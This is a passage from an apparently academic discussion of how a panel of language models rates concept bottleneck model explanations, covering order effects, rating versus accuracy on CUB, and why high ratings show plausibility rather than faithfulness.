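The panel therefore captures part of what people prefer. The first two figures may be somewhat too high, because Karadag and colleagues chose this panel and scale after comparing several options on the same judgements. With ties included, one of the five models alone did slightly better than the panel, at 57.5%. Scoring each explanation separately also avoids the effect of presentation order. When the models compared two explanations directly, swapping their order changed the preferred one in 17% to 33% of cases.

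CBMs rank very differently by rating than by accuracy. On CUB, V2C-CBM had the second-highest accuracy of five models, 83.0%, but the lowest rating, 0.31. CaBM, which classifies from written captions, had the highest rating, 0.71, with an accuracy of 76.9%.

A high rating shows only that an explanation is plausible, because the panel can't see how the CBM computed its concept scores. Suppose two CBMs both list "red wing" as the main reason for "red-winged blackbird", but one detects the wing and the other detects the reeds behind the bird. The panel has no basis for rating them differently. The instructions define faithfulness as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", so a faithful explanation could receive a low rating for listing misleading evidence, such as the grass around a cow.

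The display also doesn't show how much of the decision the five concepts explain. Karadag and colleagues rescale the five contributions to add up to 100%, so concepts that account for 40% of the total look the same as concepts that account for all of it. They warn that the rankings don't prove an explanation is faithful.
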